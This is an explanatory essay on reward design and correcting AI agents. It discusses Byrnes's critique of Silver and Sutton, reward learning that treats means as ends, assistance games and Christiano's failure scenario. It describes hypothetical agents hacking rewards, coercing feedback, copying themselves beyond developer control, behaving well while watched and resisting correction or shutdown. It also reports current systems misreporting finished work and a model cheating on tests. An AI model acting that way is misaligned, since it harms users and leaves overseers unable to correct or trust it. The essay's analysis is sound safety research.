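A designer can also limit how far ahead the agent plans. Byrnes accepts that an agent rewarded for improving someone's fitness over the next hour would have less reason to take control of anything. He mentions MONA, a DeepMind technique meant to stop agents from carrying out long plans that people can't follow, but considers it too limiting. He regrets that the most useful agents will, he expects, need long-term goals. The limit would be especially damaging for a climate agent, because one that looked only a year ahead would count the whole cost of planting a forest but hardly any of the carbon it stores.

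### Changing the proxy at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a person who changes the proxy at regular intervals, based on how the agent has divided the resources so far. They show that in theory these changes can leave people better off even if the agent pursues each proxy in an unhelpful way.

Suppose the recommendation company rewards A + B and plans to reconsider when both reach 5. If the agent takes resources equally from diversity and well-being, utility peaks at 20 at that point. But the company doesn't control where the resources come from. If the agent takes them all from diversity, utility peaks at 19.4, when A and B are about 4.1. By the time they reach 5, diversity has fallen to 1 and utility to 18. A company that checked more often would notice the fall sooner and could add diversity to the proxy.

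The company therefore needs to know the state of all four attributes at each check, even if it can't measure them in between. The agent must be unable to do much damage between checks, and any damage must be reversible. The agent also has to let the company change its reward.

These conditions are realistic for a firm whose agent chooses delivery routes, since a yearly survey of drivers and customers would reveal most of the harm. They are less realistic for the climate. A review every five years would detect a rise in food prices, but once acidified water has reached the deep ocean, the damage lasts for centuries. The parties can also manipulate regular reviews, as some HFC-23 factories did with their baselines.

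### Silver and Sutton's two levels

Silver and Sutton propose making such corrections part of the learning process. In their scheme, a neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and returns a single reward. A simple version for the goal "improve my fitness" might be

reward = θ₁ × steps + θ₂ × hours of sleep − θ₃ × resting heart rate.

The agent learns to increase this reward at the lower level, while at the upper level the program adjusts the weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ to increase the user's reported satisfaction. If she says she is exhausted, the program can lower the weight on steps, and the agent stops urging her to take midnight walks. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can direct a lot of learning from measurements in this way.

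Silver has applied the idea to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips covers the whole world with them. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggested that a system aiming at human well-being would detect people's distress and change its combination of signals before things went that far. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

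The scheme assumes a single user. The program will probably learn to put little weight on smoke if the workshop's owner provides the feedback, and much more if the neighbours do. If both provide it, the program needs a rule for combining two satisfaction scores, which brings back the problems of units, exaggeration and future people who can't report anything.

### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes pictures the upper level as a small learning program connected to two buttons, one for good and one for bad. The program sets weights on perhaps 100 inputs, such as the user's body mass index or a company's profit. He says he may have misread the proposal, which is only a brief sketch. He calls the range of possible settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and his main objection is that adjusting the weights can't help if every possible setting is dangerous.

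He supports this with examples of what a very capable agent could do. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and prevent anyone from switching it off. If the reward is a Spanish exam result five years from now, the agent could bribe the examiner. Different weights would reward different tricks. Basing the reward on feedback doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent could increase its reward by forcing people to give good feedback or by changing them so that they do.

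Feedback may also arrive too late. Byrnes considers agents that choose between plans using a learned estimate of each plan's value, which the reward corrects only after the agent has carried out the plan. That is soon enough to correct a bad exercise routine, but too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward or copy the agent to computers its developers don't control.

Byrnes agrees that trial and correction works today. When the boat in OpenAI's racing game circled the lagoon, its developers could change the reward. He expects correction to keep working until an agent can foresee that its developers will correct it. Such an agent could behave well while they were watching and prepare to resist them.

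He claims that every reward in the family is exploitable but does not prove it. Instead, he invites Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function so that he can show how an agent would exploit it. He thinks a safe reward probably exists, because some clever and ambitious people are also kind, and something in the human brain's reward system must make kindness feel worthwhile. But he says nobody knows how that part of the brain works.

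The examples also assume an agent that can overpower or outwit the people correcting it. If an agent can only send suggestions about exercise, adjusting the weights based on the user's satisfaction may work well.

In the discussion below Byrnes's essay, a reader suggested that agents prone to exploiting their rewards would also be bad at business, so developers would have to solve this problem before they could get very capable agents. Byrnes disagreed, arguing that an owner could press a reward button only after the money had arrived in the bank and a waiting period had passed. An agent able to learn from such rare rewards would make its owner rich until it became capable of seizing the button.

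This is a convincing account of how profit could work as a reward in the short term, but the arrangement protects only the owner. The neighbours have no button, and the smoke in their houses doesn't change the bank balance. Even with a one-year waiting period, a profit-based reward would have reinforced Wells Fargo's sales practices for more than a decade before the scandal.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered in a thread there. In his talks, Sutton tends to question whether people should control the goals of advanced AI systems at all. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that giving such systems autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He believes that such control would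 hinder cooperation, which he regards as the source of everything good.

Byrnes answers this view with the example of the Europeans who reached the Americas. They could have gained by trading peacefully with the people who lived there, but they could gain even more by killing or enslaving them and taking what they had. Cooperation with a much stronger party is safe only if that party cares about the weaker one or can't profit by betraying it. Sutton is right that control can be abused, particularly if one government or company holds it, but this doesn't make it easier to find a reward that would lead a powerful agent to cooperate.

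### When people reward a step on the way

Even feedback that nobody has manipulated can mislead an agent, because people often choose something only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant that concludes she enjoys vegetables will cook more of them. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, a healthier ice cream would serve her better.

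Using a model with three states, they show that this kind of mistake can be disastrous. Suppose an agent manages climate diplomacy, and every week is either an ordinary week, a week of talks or the week in which countries sign an agreement. An ordinary week is worth 0, a week of talks costs 1, and signing is worth 100. In an ordinary week the agent has a 1 per cent chance of getting talks started. It can then conclude them with an agreement the following week or prolong them, and after an agreement, ordinary weeks return. The best policy always moves on to the next stage, and its average value per week is

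0.01 × (100 − 1) / (1 + 2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97.

Suppose the agent has to learn these rewards by watching people choose between short sequences of events. People prefer a sequence that ends in talks to one that ends in an ordinary week, because talks lead to agreements. In Marklund and colleagues' model, people judge a sequence by adding the rewards along the way to the long-run value of the state where it ends. The usual learning method assumes that they consider only the rewards along the way. If each choice is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, with unlimited data the method learns the long-run values and treats them as rewards.

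| | Ordinary week | Talks | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 97 | 99 |

The learned rewards are relative to an ordinary week. An agent trained on the second row would prolong the talks for ever and collect 97 a week, while people would lose 1 a week, which is the worst possible average for them in the model. A much smaller mistake can have the same effect. If the other two rewards are correct, the agent will never conclude the talks if it values a week of them at more than 0.99, less than 1 per cent of the value of signing.

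Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the mistake so harmful: the goal is very valuable but the agent can't reach it often, and the step before it is unrewarding in itself but the agent can repeat or prolong it. Their theorem covers only the three-state model, and they acknowledge that their definition of the mistake is probably too strict to fit real cases exactly. They describe a milder case from research published in 2018, in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge using rewards inferred from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder on the way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

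They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists may start by asking a patient to wait one minute before washing, then gradually lengthen the wait. An agent that learned from transcripts of such sessions might reward the short waits for their own sake. It would then have a reason never to cure anyone, since cured patients stop coming to therapy. Its provider would presumably notice and correct this, but the agent might then reward some other intermediate step instead.

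*Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Van Roy (2025), describes a possible solution in which the learning program models people as considering both immediate rewards and long-run value, and estimates the two separately from their choices. This addresses the cause of the problem, but as the diplomacy example shows, even a small remaining error can still cause it. A designer who already knows that talks are only a means could use a potential-based reward, which credits the agent once for starting talks but not for prolonging them.

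Silver and Sutton's upper level could go wrong in the same way, because people are often pleased by signs of progress. Users could wait until a project is finished to report their satisfaction, but the program would then receive very few reports.

### Agents that ask first

Van Roy uses the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result. The genie in Van Roy's version could have prevented this by asking, "are you really sure? even food?" An agent that treats its reward as possibly wrong has a reason to ask before it does anything drastic.

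Suppose an agent can fix ocean acidification quickly, which is worth 10, by using up oxygen from the air. If people care about the oxygen, using it subtracts 1,000. A slower plan uses no oxygen and is worth 7. The agent can also ask people whether they care about oxygen, which subtracts 1, and then choose the better plan. The expected values depend on how likely the agent thinks people are to care.

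| Chance that people care about oxygen | Fast plan | Slow plan | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −40 | 7 | 8.85 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 7 | 8.997 |
| 0% | 10 | 7 | 9 |

If the agent assigns a 5 per cent probability to oxygen mattering, it asks before acting, but at 0.1 per cent it narrowly prefers to go ahead without asking. An agent that has never considered whether oxygen matters acts as if there were no chance that it does. The protection therefore works only if the designers give the agent a wide enough range of possible objectives, and they can overlook oxygen when doing this as easily as when writing a fixed reward.

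Inverse reward design is meant to widen that range. The agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted in the situations they had in mind. If none of the plans they considered affected oxygen, the agent can infer almost nothing about oxygen's importance from its absence in the reward, so it should be cautious about any plan that uses a lot of it. But almost every real plan has some effect the designers didn't consider, so an agent that is too cautious would do very little.

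In an assistance game, a person and an agent pursue the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent learns about it from what the person says and does. Van Roy refers to a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues that developed this approach. If the person tries to switch the agent off, that is evidence that the agent's plan is bad, so it has a reason to comply. This reason depends on the agent's uncertainty and disappears once it is sure that it understands the reward better than the person does.

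This is harder when several people have different interests, because there is no single hidden reward to discover. Suppose a plan benefits a fishing fleet by 10 and harms a coastal town by 6. An agent could learn both numbers exactly and still not know whether to go ahead, because that depends on how much weight each party gets. It could treat the weights as uncertain too, but observing the fleet and the town won't reveal the right ones, so the outcome depends on its designers' assumptions.

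The agent also has to ask someone what they want, and it may not ask those with the most at stake. Midas's daughter had more to lose from his wish than he did, but she had no say in it. If any party can switch the agent off, each has a veto, and a coal company could stop a climate agent that an island state badly needed. If the agent learns from people's behaviour, a party that knows this can exaggerate its alarm to influence the agent.

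Asking also takes people's time, especially if they have to compare long, complicated plans. Van Roy describes how AI systems could help. One system could recommend a plan and explain why, so that a person only had to agree or disagree, or two systems could argue for opposing plans. But the person would then be judging an explanation or a debate, and training could teach the systems to be persuasive instead of right.

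### Corrections that rely on measures

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument about whole societies in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He expected AI to make people much better at achieving goals they can measure, without helping as much with goals they can't. For instance, it is easier to tell whether someone has been persuaded than whether they understand the truth.

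Christiano imagined firms using AI to pursue profit, at first mostly by serving their customers but eventually by manipulating those customers and influencing regulators. People would notice some of these problems and try to fix them. But they would need other measures, such as the number of complaints or investor satisfaction, to judge whether the fixes were working, and AI systems would be optimising those measures too. Large reforms would meet resistance from all the systems whose goals they threatened. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

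This is a problem for most of the remedies above, because a limit on smoke needs a meter, a periodic review needs a survey, and Silver and Sutton's scheme needs honest reports of satisfaction.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in 2019 that economic research on employers and the people who work for them doesn't predict a disaster of this kind. People regularly hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do, and usually both sides benefit. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed this research and concluded that it didn't settle the matter, partly because its models rarely deal with agents far more capable than their employers. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, for example, the employer knows that the unmeasured task exists and can always go back to paying a flat salary, whereas people in Christiano's scenario gradually lose the ability to tell when they should make such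 a change.

Some measures are much harder to manipulate than others. For example, people can tell whether their own house has flooded without relying on a survey. A government could also have an office with no stake in the results measure people's health or income, and keep those figures out of every agent's reward. This would make manipulation harder, but an agent could still gain by influencing the office if the office's conclusions determined whether the agent was allowed to continue.

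Some early evidence on how well people correct current AI systems comes from Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. It reports that the systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These are one person's observations, with no count of how often this happens, but they fit Christiano's argument, since large and difficult tasks are generally the hardest to check.

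In 2025 Byrnes predicted that AI companies would correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon and without any new ideas. In April 2026 the Redwood author was still describing similar behaviour in current systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol later cheated in METR's tests. Byrnes thought ordinary correction would fail only with much more capable agents, but it already seems to have worked less well than he expected.

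People did notice these faults, however. Christiano's scenario would be harder to recognise, because the people checking the work would be increasingly satisfied with it. They would need slower checks, such as whether a program still works a year later or whether a town that reported good flood protection stays dry in the next storm.
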